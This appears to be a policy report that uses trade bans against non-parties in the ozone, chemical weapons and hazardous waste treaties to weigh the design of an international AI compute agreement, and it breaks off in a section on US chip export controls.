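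Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues located much of the source a year later, also in *Nature*. They used stations on Jeju in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which take measurements often enough to detect individual plumes of polluted air, and traced the plumes back to their origins with computer models of the wind. Emissions from eastern mainland China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which accounted for at least 40–60% of the global rise. Most of the increase in eastern China came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The stations could not detect emissions from western China, and much of the world had no suitable stations, so the source of the rest of the global rise is uncertain.

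The Fund had paid to convert China's foam industry away from CFC-11, but in July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group based in London, reported that 18 companies in ten provinces had admitted to using it in foam. CFC-11 was cheaper than the legal alternatives and worked well.

China responded by inspecting more than a thousand companies nationwide in 2018. The inspectors reported illegal CFC-11 at only about ten of them, in quantities far too small to explain the emissions. The government shut down illegal workshops, tightened its checks on the industry and promised to build its own network for monitoring the chemicals in the air.

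In 2021 Montzka's team reported that global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, returning to their 2008–2012 average. A companion study using the Korean and Japanese stations found that emissions from eastern China had returned to their pre-2013 level. The illegal production will still have a long effect because much of the gas is trapped in foam, where Montzka's team estimated that an extra 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes had accumulated.

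The treaty's bodies acted cautiously. At their meeting in Quito in November 2018, the parties asked their scientific and technical panels to investigate and called on all governments to stop any illegal production. The Executive Committee questioned China about how it monitored its foam industry and asked for further reports. The parties did not declare China in breach of the treaty or restrict its trade, although they still had the list of responses they had used against Russia in 1995.

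One defence of this restraint is that it worked. Emissions were falling within about a year of the first study, and a formal accusation might have made China less willing to cooperate. There was also no evidence that the Chinese government had approved the production, whereas Russia had openly announced that it would miss its deadline. China's remaining money from the Fund and the bad publicity may both have encouraged it to act, but the record doesn't show which mattered more.

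The treaty's own reporting system missed the unreported CFC-11 production. Parties report their own production, and checks on China's licensed factories could not reveal unlicensed ones. Emissions began rising around 2012, but scientists did not announce the rise until 2018. They could detect it only because CFC-11 crosses borders and foreign stations could measure it. A compute agreement would have no equivalent way to detect a secret training run, because satellites can spot a large data centre but cannot show what its chips are computing.

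According to KT Press, governments at the Kigali meeting in November 2026 were again dealing with a gap between what countries had reported and what monitoring stations had measured. This time the gas was HFC-23, a by-product of chemical manufacturing that traps over 14,000 times as much heat as carbon dioxide.

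## Later amendments and statistical studies of why states ratified

Governments have amended the Montreal Protocol five times. A state that does not ratify an amendment is a non-party for the chemicals it added, so each time governments had to choose again, as in 1987, whether to join, but with different chemicals, funding and threatened trade restrictions. These choices are the closest thing to a repeated experiment in the history of the ozone agreements.

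Countries were slow to ratify even where nobody objected. *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, a World Bank working paper (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman 2023), reports that industrial countries took an average of 4.4 years to ratify the London Amendment of 1990, and Article 5 countries took 7.8. For the Copenhagen Amendment of 1992, the averages were 5.4 and 7.9 years, respectively.

Delays like these would severely weaken a compute agreement. If the compute needed to match a given model halves every eight months, as an estimate cited by CNAS suggests, it would fall to about a hundredth in the time the average industrial country took to ratify the London Amendment. Members would need to change their limits through adjustments that bind everyone without ratification, as the ozone parties do when they change a timetable.

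### The ban on trade in HCFCs

HCFCs, the first substitutes for CFCs, also damage ozone, though less. The Copenhagen Amendment limited their consumption, and the Beijing Amendment of 1999 limited their production. The Beijing Amendment also required the states that ratified it to stop trading HCFCs with non-parties from 1 January 2004.

This left it unclear whether states that had ratified the Copenhagen amendment but not the Beijing amendment counted as non-parties for HCFCs. Article 4 defines a non-party, for any given chemical, as a state that "has not agreed to be bound by the control measures in effect", and these states had agreed to one set of HCFC controls but not the other.

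The parties settled the question in late 2003, weeks before the ban began. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XV/3*, no Article 5 country would count as a non-party for HCFCs until 2016, whatever it had ratified, because no HCFC limits applied to those countries before then. Every other state had to ratify both the Copenhagen and Beijing amendments. A state that had not done so could still trade until the end of the parties' 2005 meeting if, by 31 March 2004, it declared that it intended to ratify Beijing, certified that it was complying with the Copenhagen limits, and submitted supporting data.

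The ban of 2004 applied only to industrial countries, which make up 51 of today's 198 parties, and even they could get a grace period of almost two years. When that period ended, the parties gave Belgium, Poland, Portugal and Tajikistan the exemption for non-parties that comply. Belgium and Portugal had a lot of trade to lose and did not object to the treaty. No one enforced the ban against them, and they were probably slow to ratify because they expected this.

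The ban applied later to developing (Article 5) countries. In 2007 the parties brought forward these countries' HCFC freeze from 2016 to 2013, and *Decision XX/9* moved the trade ban to the same date. This gave countries that had not ratified about four years' notice.

Some of the last states to ratify did so in that period. Ratification of the London and Copenhagen Amendments became universal in 2012, two decades after the parties adopted them and a year before the ban reached developing countries. But seven states that had not ratified the Beijing Amendment, including Kenya, Ecuador and Haiti, received exemptions in 2012 instead of ratifying, according to the Ozone Secretariat's list of decisions. Mauritania was the last state to ratify Beijing, in 2014.

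The timing suggests that the deadline led a few late states to ratify sooner. It can't explain why most states ratified, since the average Article 5 country had accepted Copenhagen by about 2000, more than a decade before it could have lost any trade in HCFCs. The exemptions also weakened the deadline. Each one went to a state that was already complying, so refusing it would not have helped the ozone layer, but together they showed governments that ratifying late had few consequences.

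### Kigali: a ban that starts in 2033

According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), use of HFCs was growing by 10–15% a year when the parties adopted the amendment to limit them in 2016, largely because HFCs were replacing CFCs and HCFCs. By restricting those older chemicals, the treaty had helped to create this climate problem. Lundberg and colleagues estimate that each 1% cut in a country's HCFC limit was associated with a rise of about 0.2% in its HFC emissions.

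The Kigali Amendment bans imports of HFCs from non-parties and exports to them (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*, 2024). The rest of the amendment took effect on 1 January 2019, but the trade ban begins on 1 January 2033, a date also given in the United Nations' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. The ban also needed ratification by at least 70 states. The amendment reached that total in April 2019, without counting the EU's own ratification, which is excluded because its members' ratifications count. The ban will therefore start in 2033 unless the parties change the treaty.

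The amendment does not explain the long wait, but its schedules suggest a reason. Ten hot countries, mostly in the Gulf and South Asia, have until 2028 to freeze their HFC use and until 2032 to start cutting it. By 2033 every group of countries will have begun its cuts, so, as with HCFCs, no state will face the ban before its own limits apply. The drawback is that most industrial countries will by then have cut their HFC use to 30% of the baseline, so a non-party that exports HFCs will have much less trade to lose.

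An older rule might already put some pressure on states outside the Kigali Amendment. Under Article 3, a party calculating its consumption cannot subtract exports to non-parties, and the Kigali text postpones only the changes to Article 4. However, the definition that makes a state outside an amendment a non-party applies "for the purposes of this Article", meaning Article 4, so it is unclear whether the Article 3 rule covers a state that belongs to the Protocol but not to Kigali.

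Apart from that possible exception, every government that has ratified Kigali did so at least six years before it would have faced a trade penalty. By 18 November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%* (2026). The table combines that total with dates from the Ozone Secretariat's *Status of ratification, acceptance or approval of the Kigali Amendment* (2025) and three late additions for 2025 from the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Looking back on 2025*.

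| Year | Parties outside at the start | Ratified during the year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 198 | 23 | 12% |
| 2018 | 175 | 42 | 24% |
| 2019 | 133 | 26 | 20% |
| 2020 | 107 | 21 | 20% |
| 2021 | 86 | 17 | 20% |
| 2022 | 69 | 17 | 25% |
| 2023 | 52 | 9 | 17% |
| 2024 | 43 | 8 | 19% |
| 2025 | 35 | 9 | 26% |
| 2026, to 18 November | 26 | 4 | 15% |

The number of ratifications per year fell steeply, but mostly because fewer states were left. From 2018 to 2025, between 17% and 26% of the remaining states ratified each year. This share, called the hazard rate, usually drops over time because the most willing states ratify first. Here it held up, so something was probably still pushing the later states to ratify, but it can't have been a trade ban that was years away.

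Within individual years, ratifications did cluster, mostly around events unrelated to trade. Ten states ratified between 13 and 17 November 2017, taking the total past the 20 needed for the amendment to enter into force. It could not have taken effect before 2019 anyway, so hurrying did not bring it into force sooner. UNEP reports that Kuwait, Oman and Papua New Guinea all ratified within a nine-day period around the parties' 2024 meeting. Hot countries were also over-represented among the later states. Six of the 14 parties that ratified between January 2024 and October 2025 were among the ten with the later freeze. Their limits depend on how much they use in 2024–2026, so they joined while their obligations were being set.

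China ratified in June 2021, India that September and the United States in October 2022. The 22 parties that have not ratified include the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Iran, which are the most populous, and Algeria, Iraq, Sudan, Ukraine, Myanmar, Uzbekistan and several small island states. Several are at war or recovering from one, and most are developing countries that could expect money from the Multilateral Fund. Together they have less than 8% of the world's population. None has an economy on the scale of China's or India's, so the ban will apply to states that matter little to the HFC market.

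### Trade agreements that mention the Protocol

Few statistical studies examine why states joined the Montreal Protocol. Lundberg and colleagues call the economics literature on the Protocol small and cite one study of why countries joined, by Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg in 2003. Their own paper covers the four amendments from 1990 to 1999. It leaves out the original treaty because most countries had joined it before any trade agreement mentioned it.

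They wanted to know whether trade agreements made governments ratify sooner. A regional trade agreement lowers barriers between its members, but Article 4 still bars trade in the controlled chemicals with any member that has not ratified, so each member has a reason to want the others to ratify. Some agreements also require their members to control ozone-depleting substances or comply with the Protocol. A World Bank database lists 44 agreements with such a clause. The earliest, from 1994, were the North American Free Trade Agreement and a common market in eastern and southern Africa.

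For each year after an amendment's adoption, the researchers recorded which countries had not yet ratified it, how many trade agreements each had signed, and how many of those contained an ozone clause. They used two models to estimate how the hazard rate changed with each further agreement or clause. A Cox model compares countries that had not yet ratified in a given year, adjusting for region, income and Article 5 status. A Poisson model adds a separate term for every country, so it mostly compares each country with itself over time. The researchers prefer the Poisson model because it accounts for any fixed trait of a country, such as its legal system.

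| Amendment | Increase per trade agreement (Cox / Poisson) | Further increase per ozone clause (Cox / Poisson) |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | 36% / 45% | 30% / 22% |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 14% / 33% | 34% / 180% |
| Montreal, 1997 | 5% / 61% | 10% / 112% |
| Beijing, 1999 | 8% / 48% | 16% / 77% |

These are proportional increases. If a state had a 20% chance of ratifying in a given year, a 36% increase would raise it to about 27%.

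In both the Cox and Poisson models, states with more trade agreements ratified sooner. All four estimates for clauses are statistically distinguishable from zero in the Poisson model, but none is in the Cox model, so the case that a clause speeds up ratification depends on the Poisson model.

That model's estimates are probably too high because it compares each country with itself over time. A country's record ends when it ratifies an amendment, so ratification always comes in the last year recorded. The number of agreements it has signed never goes down, so that is also at its highest in the last year. The comparison will therefore tend to link the two even if neither affects the other. The model includes a term for each calendar year, but this removes only the part of the rise that all countries share. Some of the results are hard to believe when extrapolated. For the Montreal Amendment,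 ten more trade agreements would multiply the hazard rate by more than a hundred.

Causation could also run the other way, since a government may accept a clause because it is about to ratify anyway. Or a third factor could explain both the clause and the ratification. For example, a government that has opened up to the world may sign trade agreements and environmental treaties in the same few years. The researchers note that the clauses came too late to affect most ratifications of the London and Copenhagen Amendments, so the estimates for those amendments mostly describe late ratifiers.

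Even at face value, the results bear on Article 4 only indirectly. The ban applied to every outsider at the same time, so the estimates can't show what would have happened without it. They do suggest that states with more trade to protect ratified faster, as we would expect if the ban worked. But partners in a trade agreement can also press a state to ratify by withholding market access unrelated to refrigerants.

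The same study linked clauses to what countries did after joining. In the three years after signing a trade agreement without a clause, countries used about 70% more CFCs relative to their treaty targets than before, though on average they stayed within the targets. Clauses more than offset this increase, whether or not they were enforceable. But in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, a set of conference slides by Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022), the increase shrinks to about 13% and loses statistical significance when the model allows for changes common to all countries in a year, while the estimate for clauses hardly changes. The 2023 paper describes the results with that allowance as "quite similar", which is true of the estimate for clauses but not of the one for trade agreements.

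### Why the causes are hard to separate

The import ban, the Fund and the export ban all began between 1990 and 1993, while substitutes for CFCs were reaching the market. Ratifications rose over the same period, so their dates alone make it hard to tell how much each of at least three possible explanations contributed to the increase.

The usual way to separate the effect of the trade ban from that of the Fund is to compare states. If the ban mattered most, countries that imported all their CFCs should have joined before those that made their own. If money mattered most, only countries that could draw on the Fund should have moved after June 1990. But these groups tend to overlap, because a poor country without a chemical industry usually imported its CFCs, qualified for the Fund and depended on foreign companies for substitutes. Eligibility could also change. South Korea cut its use of the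 chemicals partly to qualify as an Article 5 country.

The causes also strengthened one another, as cheaper substitutes lowered the cost of joining and the Fund brought in two of the outsiders' largest potential trading partners. It may therefore be impossible to say what share of the ratifications each cause produced.

Later amendments help separate some of these causes. The London and Kigali Amendments both offered money, but London's trade ban was less than three years away at adoption, while Kigali's was 16 years away. Substitutes were also available for many uses of the chemicals Kigali covered. States ratified Kigali slightly faster. Seven years after its adoption, 155 countries had ratified it, or 78% of the Protocol's parties. At the same point for London, in 1997, 116 countries had ratified, or 71% of the parties at the time by the OECD's count.

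Bans may still make a difference, because the circumstances in 2016 were much easier. Nearly every government had an ozone office by then, whose officials had been through ratification several times. The Fund also spent $18.7 million in 141 countries, about $130,000 each, partly to support ratification of Kigali, according to a draft of the Ozone Secretariat's tenth-anniversary note. And the states considering Kigali already belonged to a treaty that worked, unlike those deciding in 1988.

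### Which explanations survive

More than 170 parties accepted limits on HFCs years before anyone could have refused to trade with them, so the threat of losing trade soon is not always necessary to get states to accept new controls. But all of them already belonged to the Montreal Protocol, most for two decades or more. A compute agreement would start with no members and no trust between the main rivals, which is much closer to the situation in 1987 than in 2016.

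A trade ban was also not enough to bring states in quickly. Most developing countries were slow to join before the Fund existed, and Belgium and Portugal were slow to accept the HCFC controls.

The Fund's money can't fully explain why states ratified, since industrial countries paid into the Fund and still ratified the London Amendment more than three years sooner on average than the developing countries the Fund was meant to help. The Fund may still have had an effect, because without it developing countries might have ratified even later or not joined at all.

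According to the OECD study, the Fund won over the largest holdouts, and the ban then made staying out unattractive for the rest. This account fits the whole ratification record, but so does a more modest one, in which most governments would eventually have joined to protect the ozone layer and their standing with other states, and the ban mainly hurried those with exports at risk and the last few stragglers. The statistical studies can't distinguish between the two accounts. The difference matters for a compute agreement, because under the modest account a ban would have little effect on a state that saw a strategic advantage in staying out.

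The Kigali Amendment will provide one more test of whether a trade ban leads states to ratify. If about a fifth of the remaining non-parties keep ratifying each year, as they have since 2018, around six of the 22 will still be outside when the ban begins in January 2033. A rush of ratifications in 2031 and 2032 that left no non-parties would suggest that the ban was the cause. But with so few states left, two or three governments ratifying for unrelated reasons would be enough to produce the same result.

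## Two other treaties that bar trade with outsiders: chemical weapons and hazardous waste

Two other treaties also stop their members from trading certain goods with non-parties, and they provide some evidence about how such bans work outside ozone. The ozone record can't show how a ban works between states that see each other as military threats. The Chemical Weapons Convention outlaws a whole class of weapons, and the United States and China both ratified it on 25 April 1997. The Basel Convention of 1989 controls trade in hazardous waste, and the United States has never ratified it.

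### Which chemicals outsiders cannot buy

Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention may not make, keep or use chemical weapons, and they must destroy any they have. Many of the ingredients also have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both mustard gas and ballpoint ink. The treaty therefore sorts chemicals into three schedules according to how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. *Chemical Weapons Convention*, by Rautenbach and Kumar of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty, describes the rules in the table.

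| List | Examples | Trade with non-parties |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: little or no peaceful use | Sarin, ricin | Banned from the start, in April 1997 |
| Schedule 2: some commercial use | Thiodiglycol | Banned since 29 April 2000 |
| Schedule 3: large-scale commercial use | Phosgene (plastics), triethanolamine (cosmetics) | Exports allowed with an end-use certificate |

The ban on Schedule 1 chemicals deprives non-parties of almost no trade, because hardly any lawful trade in them exists. Even a party may hold no more than a tonne of them, for research, medicine or protection against attack. Schedule 3 covers the chemicals with large markets, and a non-party can still buy those if its government certifies who will use them, what for, and that nobody will re-export them. In 2003 the parties were discussing whether to ban these sales too, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing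 *Chemical Weapons Convention*, but they have not done so.

The commercial pressure to join therefore comes mainly from the ban on trade in Schedule 2 chemicals, which industry doesn't make in very large quantities. The ban also exempts consumer goods in retail packaging and some products that contain only a little of a listed chemical.

For the treaty's first three years, exporters could still sell Schedule 2 chemicals to non-parties with an end-use certificate. CRS describes this gradual tightening as an incentive to join. Governments undecided in 1997 knew the date they would lose the trade, as South Korea did with CFCs.

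Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the Chemical Weapons Convention has no exemption for a non-party that follows the rules. Its wording is also stricter, because it lets parties send Schedule 2 chemicals only to other parties. On its face, that shuts out Taiwan whether or not Taiwan counts as a state. If a chip agreement copied that wording, its members would lose access to TSMC's factories in Taiwan unless they treated Taiwan as covered by China's membership or wrote a special rule for it.

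Enforcement varies between parties. The US Commerce Department's export control office, BIS, prohibits American companies from selling Schedule 2 chemicals to non-parties. But by July 2023 only 130 of the 193 parties had full legislation on reporting transfers of these chemicals, according to OPCW (2024). The exports one party declares often don't match the imports another declares. Rautenbach and Kumar attribute this to weak laws, poorly informed customs officers and traders, differing definitions and clerical errors. Some mismatches are therefore innocent, but they would still make illegal sales harder to notice.

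### The US Senate vote

The United States had insisted on the trade penalties under Presidents Reagan and Bush. Joe Biden, then the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, reminded his colleagues of this at a hearing on 15 April 1997, according to the committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997). The country was then two weeks away from facing the penalties itself.

Under its minimum participation clause, the treaty entered into force 180 days after the 65th ratification, which came from Hungary in October 1996. A month earlier, the treaty's supporters in the US Senate had postponed a vote because they weren't sure of winning it. Once Hungary had ratified, the United States had to ratify before the treaty took effect or start as a non-party.

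Supporters used this to argue for ratification. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, told the committee that if the United States stayed out, its allies would have to restrict their trade with it. A White House fact sheet, FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, warned that restrictions meant for "rogue states" would fall on American chemical companies. Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, argued that the country would join the "pariah nations" the treaty was supposed to isolate.

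The sums involved were small. The White House fact sheet cited an industry estimate that $600 million of sales a year were at risk. The same estimate appears in the Congressional Record (1997), where it amounts to 1% of $60 billion in chemical exports. Opponents cited a later, lower figure from the industry. According to RPC's *Important Questions Remain* (1997), a paper from the Senate Republicans' policy committee, the Chemical Manufacturers Association now put the upper bound at $227 million of exports, or 0.38% of the total, and $426 million of imports.

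The newer figures for exports and imports add up to $653 million, so the older estimate may have covered trade in both directions. If so, supporters were wrong to describe all of it as lost sales. The RPC paper argued that American companies could make the imported chemicals themselves, and that their gains would probably make up for the lost exports in the long run. South Korea's position on CFCs was similar, but the trade at stake was a much larger part of its economy.

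The industry did lobby hard. In 1996 the heads of 53 chemical companies warned that staying out might cost the United States its standing as "the world's preferred supplier" of chemicals. The day before the April hearing, the association's board signed a letter asking Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, to support the treaty. The board argued that the treaty would make other countries do what the United States was already doing, and did not mention lost exports or the treaty's trade penalties. Frederick Webber, the association's president, made much the same case at the hearing and gave no figure for lost trade.

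Webber had a reason not to mention lost trade in the letter, because opponents were accusing the industry of wanting to sell dangerous chemicals to hostile governments. *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, suggested that the prospect of sales to countries like Iran might explain the industry's support, and the publisher Steve Forbes had spoken of "blood money". So the omission does not show that companies were indifferent to lost trade. The association had backed the treaty for more than a decade and had helped to write the inspection rules, which is better evidence that companies had other motives.

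The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April by 74 votes to 26. It needed two-thirds, so it would have failed if eight supporters had voted against it, and the trade argument may have persuaded that many senators. But senators had heard about the lost exports in 1996, when the treaty's supporters could not count on enough votes. The later changes were the deadline and a series of concessions. The White House accepted 28 conditions, including limits on American payments to the OPCW and a requirement for a search warrant when a company refused an inspection. Clinton also promised Lott in writing to withdraw from the treaty if it helped chemical weapons to spread, and Lott voted in favour.

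The trade penalties probably helped mostly by giving supporters a reply to another business argument. The committee's chairman, Jesse Helms, said the treaty would burden thousands of small companies with paperwork and expose their trade secrets to foreign inspectors. Supporters could reply that staying out would cost companies money too.

### The states that stayed out

According to CRS, three years after the ban on Schedule 2 sales began, Egypt, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria had not signed the treaty, and Israel had signed but not ratified it. All six were suspected of having chemical weapons or known to have had them. At a review conference in April 2003, the American delegation called for "powerful incentives" to bring the remaining countries into the treaty, which suggests the trade ban was not working on them.

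Three of these states joined later, for reasons that had little to do with buying chemicals. Libya joined in 2004, after secret talks with Britain and the United States about giving up its weapons programmes and ending its isolation. Iraq joined in 2009, six years after an American-led invasion overthrew Saddam Hussein. Syria joined in 2013, when the United States was threatening air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus. International investigators later found that Syrian forces kept using chemical weapons after Syria joined, so a state that joins under threat may not give up what the treaty bans.

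Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are the only members of the United Nations still not party to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Egypt has long linked its signature to Israel's suspected nuclear weapons, and a trade ban on a few industrial chemicals can't change that reasoning. Neither Israel nor North Korea seems likely to give up a possible military advantage for easier access to those chemicals. South Sudan became independent only in 2011.

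Rautenbach and Kumar say the treaty's trade measures have effectively promoted universal membership, but they don't identify any state that joined because of them. Most of the 193 parties never had chemical weapons and gave up little by joining, so even a weak incentive might have been enough. The high number of parties is therefore poor evidence that the ban would persuade a state that had more to give up.

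The ban was easy for members to carry out, though, because they did not want Syria to have ingredients for nerve gas whether or not it joined the treaty. That reason doesn't apply to refrigerators. Members of a compute agreement that feared an outsider's AI would have a similar reason of their own to withhold chips. But if members impose a ban mainly for their own safety, they might not want to lift it even if the outsider joins.

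### The terms for the United States and China

On paper, the treaty binds the United States and China in the same way. Each must declare its relevant factories and admit OPCW inspectors, and each has one vote among the parties. A 41-member Executive Council handles compliance, and its seats are allocated by region and the importance of each state's chemical industry.

Inspectors routinely visit declared chemical plants, and the number of visits depends on which chemicals a plant handles and in what quantities. Any party can also request a challenge inspection of a site in another party's territory, declared or not. To protect trade secrets, governments can negotiate which rooms and records inspectors see. Such negotiated limits are a useful precedent for data centres, whose owners would worry about exposing their models and customers.

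The 1998 US law implementing the treaty lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the treaty has no such provision. The law also prohibits inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. CRS reports that critics thought other countries would copy these exceptions.

Inspections also did not settle American doubts about China. In August 2003 the State Department judged that China had an active research programme on offensive chemical weapons, undeclared facilities and possibly a stockpile. It made similar accusations against Iran, Russia and Sudan. Yet the United States did not ask for a challenge inspection of any of the four countries. Its diplomats said inspectors would be unlikely to find hidden weapons and might wrongly clear a guilty state. This problem would be worse for data centres, because the same chips can run a permitted program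 one day and a forbidden one the next.

Joining did not free a state from other countries' export controls either. The Australia Group, an informal group of exporting countries that does not include China, coordinates limits on exports of chemicals that could be used in weapons. Reinsch assured senators that the United States could keep refusing sales to Iran and Libya even if both ratified. The treaty tells parties not to restrict peaceful trade in chemicals with one another, and developing countries have complained that the Australia Group does so. Its members disagree, and the Senate had approved the treaty on the condition that they confirm their controls were compatible with it.

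This matters for what a compute agreement could offer China. A ban on trade with non-parties gives a state less reason to join if trade might not resume afterward. If the United States could keep its own controls on chip exports to China after China signed, China would have much less reason to sign.

### Basel's ban and its exception

Governments negotiated the Basel Convention because companies in rich countries were sending toxic waste to poor ones. A party may not ship hazardous waste until the receiving country has agreed in writing. According to *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (de Anzizu, 2023), parties could have avoided this rule by shipping waste through non-parties. Article 4 therefore bars parties from exporting covered waste to non-parties or importing it from them.

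Article 11 lets a party trade waste with any state, including a non-party, under a separate agreement. The agreement must be at least as environmentally sound as the convention and take account of developing countries' interests, though agreements older than the convention face a looser test. Governments must notify the convention's secretariat of an agreement but don't need its approval, so the states involved judge for themselves whether their terms meet the test.

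De Anzizu, who wrote for an environmental law group that supports strict rules, thinks the lack of any check could let states evade the convention. She contrasts it with CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, which allows trade with non-parties that issue permits comparable to its own. When wildlife traders began using non-parties to launder illegal goods, the parties tightened the rule. Since 1994 they have accepted such permits only from states that give the secretariat details of the authorities and scientific institutions behind the permits.

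The Senate consented to the Basel Convention in 1992, but the president has not ratified it because Congress has never passed the laws needed to carry it out. American companies could still trade hazardous waste with Canada and Mexico under agreements from 1986, and waste for recycling with most other rich countries under an OECD arrangement.

The exception almost certainly weakened the pressure on Congress, since exporters who could still legally ship to their main customers had little reason to lobby for new legislation. It probably wasn't the only reason the United States stayed out. The country can bury or burn most of its hazardous waste at home, so even a complete ban might not have hurt it enough to make it join. Nearly all other states have joined despite the exception.

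Without Article 11, Canada and Mexico would have had to choose between the convention and their waste trade with the United States, and they might have stayed out too. The exception may therefore have brought in the neighbours but left out the largest economy. Chip-supplying countries could face the same choice if a compute agreement left out one of their biggest customers.

### Plastic waste since 2021

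Until 2021 the Basel Convention did not cover most plastic scrap, because it isn't hazardous, and American exporters could sell it to almost any country that would take it. In 2019 the parties agreed that, from 1 January 2021, exports of mixed and contaminated plastic would need the receiving country's consent. Clean, sorted plastic for recycling mostly stayed exempt.

The ban on trade with non-parties then applied to the newly listed plastic. A recycler in Malaysia, which is a party, could no longer lawfully import mixed plastic from the United States without a separate agreement between the two governments. American law did not forbid the shipment, so Malaysian customs officers had to stop it.

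In October 2020, the United States prepared for the change by signing an arrangement with Canada that kept plastic scrap moving across their border. The OECD countries could not agree on whether to apply the new rules to trade among themselves, so each country sets its own rules for that trade. Exporters of dirty plastic mainly lost lawful access to buyers in poorer countries.

This only slightly increased the disadvantage of staying out. Mixed scrap is worth little, and exporters could avoid the ban by sorting it. China, their biggest customer, had already closed its market to most foreign plastic waste in 2018, whether or not the seller's country was a party. On 1 January 2025 the parties extended the consent rules to all electronic waste, including discarded servers. The United States has not ratified in response to either change.

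De Anzizu suggests that negotiators consider going much further in a separate treaty on plastic pollution that governments have been negotiating. Parties would ban all imports from non-parties of the plastic materials, products and waste the treaty covers, and a secretariat could check how parties apply the ban. A ban on plastic goods would threaten far more trade than a ban on dirty scrap. Shepherd's *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla* (2014) proposed a non-party trade rule to bring the United States into a climate agreement. The Paris Agreement of the following year contains no such rule.

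### Why the United States joined one and not the other

Neither ban threatened the United States with a serious commercial loss, so the size of the loss can't explain why it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention but not the Basel Convention. Their different exceptions are part of the reason. American exporters could avoid the Basel ban if their government signed an agreement with a willing partner, but no side deal could restore the trade in Schedule 2 chemicals. The Montreal Protocol's exemption lies in between, because the parties decide together whether a non-party qualifies. A compute agreement would need at least that much control over exceptions. If each chip-producing country could make its own deal with an outsider, the one with the most sales to lose would do so first.

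The United States also had reason to join the Chemical Weapons Convention because only members could demand inspections of suspect sites abroad and influence how the OPCW worked. The Basel Convention has no comparable inspections, and joining it would mainly give the United States a vote on rules about waste. For a large country, the benefits of membership may matter more than the trade it loses by staying out. China, for example, might value a compute agreement more for the right to inspect American data centres than for access to chips.

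The most important difference is probably how little the United States had to give up. The Defense Department had declared about 90% of its chemical stockpile obsolete in the early 1980s, and in 1985 Congress ordered the military to destroy it. The treaty required other states to do the same and subjected them to inspection. Russia, which had the world's largest stockpile, also ratified in 1997, with American money to help destroy it. The United States had appropriated about $437 million for this by 2003. Egypt and North Korea, which had not decided to give up chemical weapons, stayed out.

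Neither the United States nor China has decided that it can do without the most powerful AI systems. Until both do, a ban on trade with outsiders would have to get them to give up something they still want, and the chemical weapons treaty's trade ban never did that by itself.

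## US chip controls: exclusion of a named country

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to stop Chinese companies from getting the most advanced AI chips, regardless of any commitments the Chinese government might make. The rules have shifted over time, including in 2026, when Washington loosened them in January and tightened them in November.

### The rule of October 2022 and its extensions

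The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first rule on 7 October 2022. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the rule, it covered advanced chips, computers containing them and equipment for making them. Sellers needed a licence to send these goods to China, and officials reviewed applications with a presumption of denial.

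Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so a rule limited to shipments from the United States would have missed most of them. BIS therefore relies on its foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods that foreign companies make with American technology, and nearly every advanced chip factory uses some of that technology.

The 2023 revision kept the licence requirement for all of China, according to the National Law Review (2023), a legal news site. The revision also barred sales to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, and added licence requirements for countries in Central Asia and the Middle East that might pass chips on. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls on chip-making equipment that December.

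### Dutch and Japanese controls on machines

The United States needs help to keep China from making its own chips, because some of the essential machines come from the Netherlands and Japan. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell China its most advanced lithography machines. In 2023 both countries began to require export licences for other kinds of chip-making equipment, Japan from July and the Netherlands from September.

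Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese rule names China. The Dutch rule applies to exports to anywhere outside the European Union, and the Japanese rule to exports to all but a list of trusted partners. On paper, this looks more like the ozone treaty's approach than the American one. In practice, the controls work much like ones that name a country, because officials decide each licence separately and neither government has published conditions that would guarantee a Chinese buyer a licence.

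The controls also depend on the goodwill of Japan and the Netherlands. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, warned that if the United States treated its allies too harshly, the two governments might refuse to restrict more machines or to limit repairs to machines already in China. In the worst case they might lift existing restrictions, which would let Chinese chipmakers catch up quickly. ASML has a lot at stake, since it expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The present controls therefore still allow a large trade in less advanced machines.

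### The AI Diffusion Rule

The early controls moved part of the trade instead of ending it. After BIS restricted chip exports to Central Asia and the Middle East in 2023, Carnegie reports, smuggling to China appeared in Southeast Asia. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS responded with the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered the whole world. The table is based on *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by CSIS, another Washington think tank. It measures computing power in H100s, the Nvidia chips that were then the industry standard.

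| Group | Examples | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies (18 countries) | Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan | No limit |
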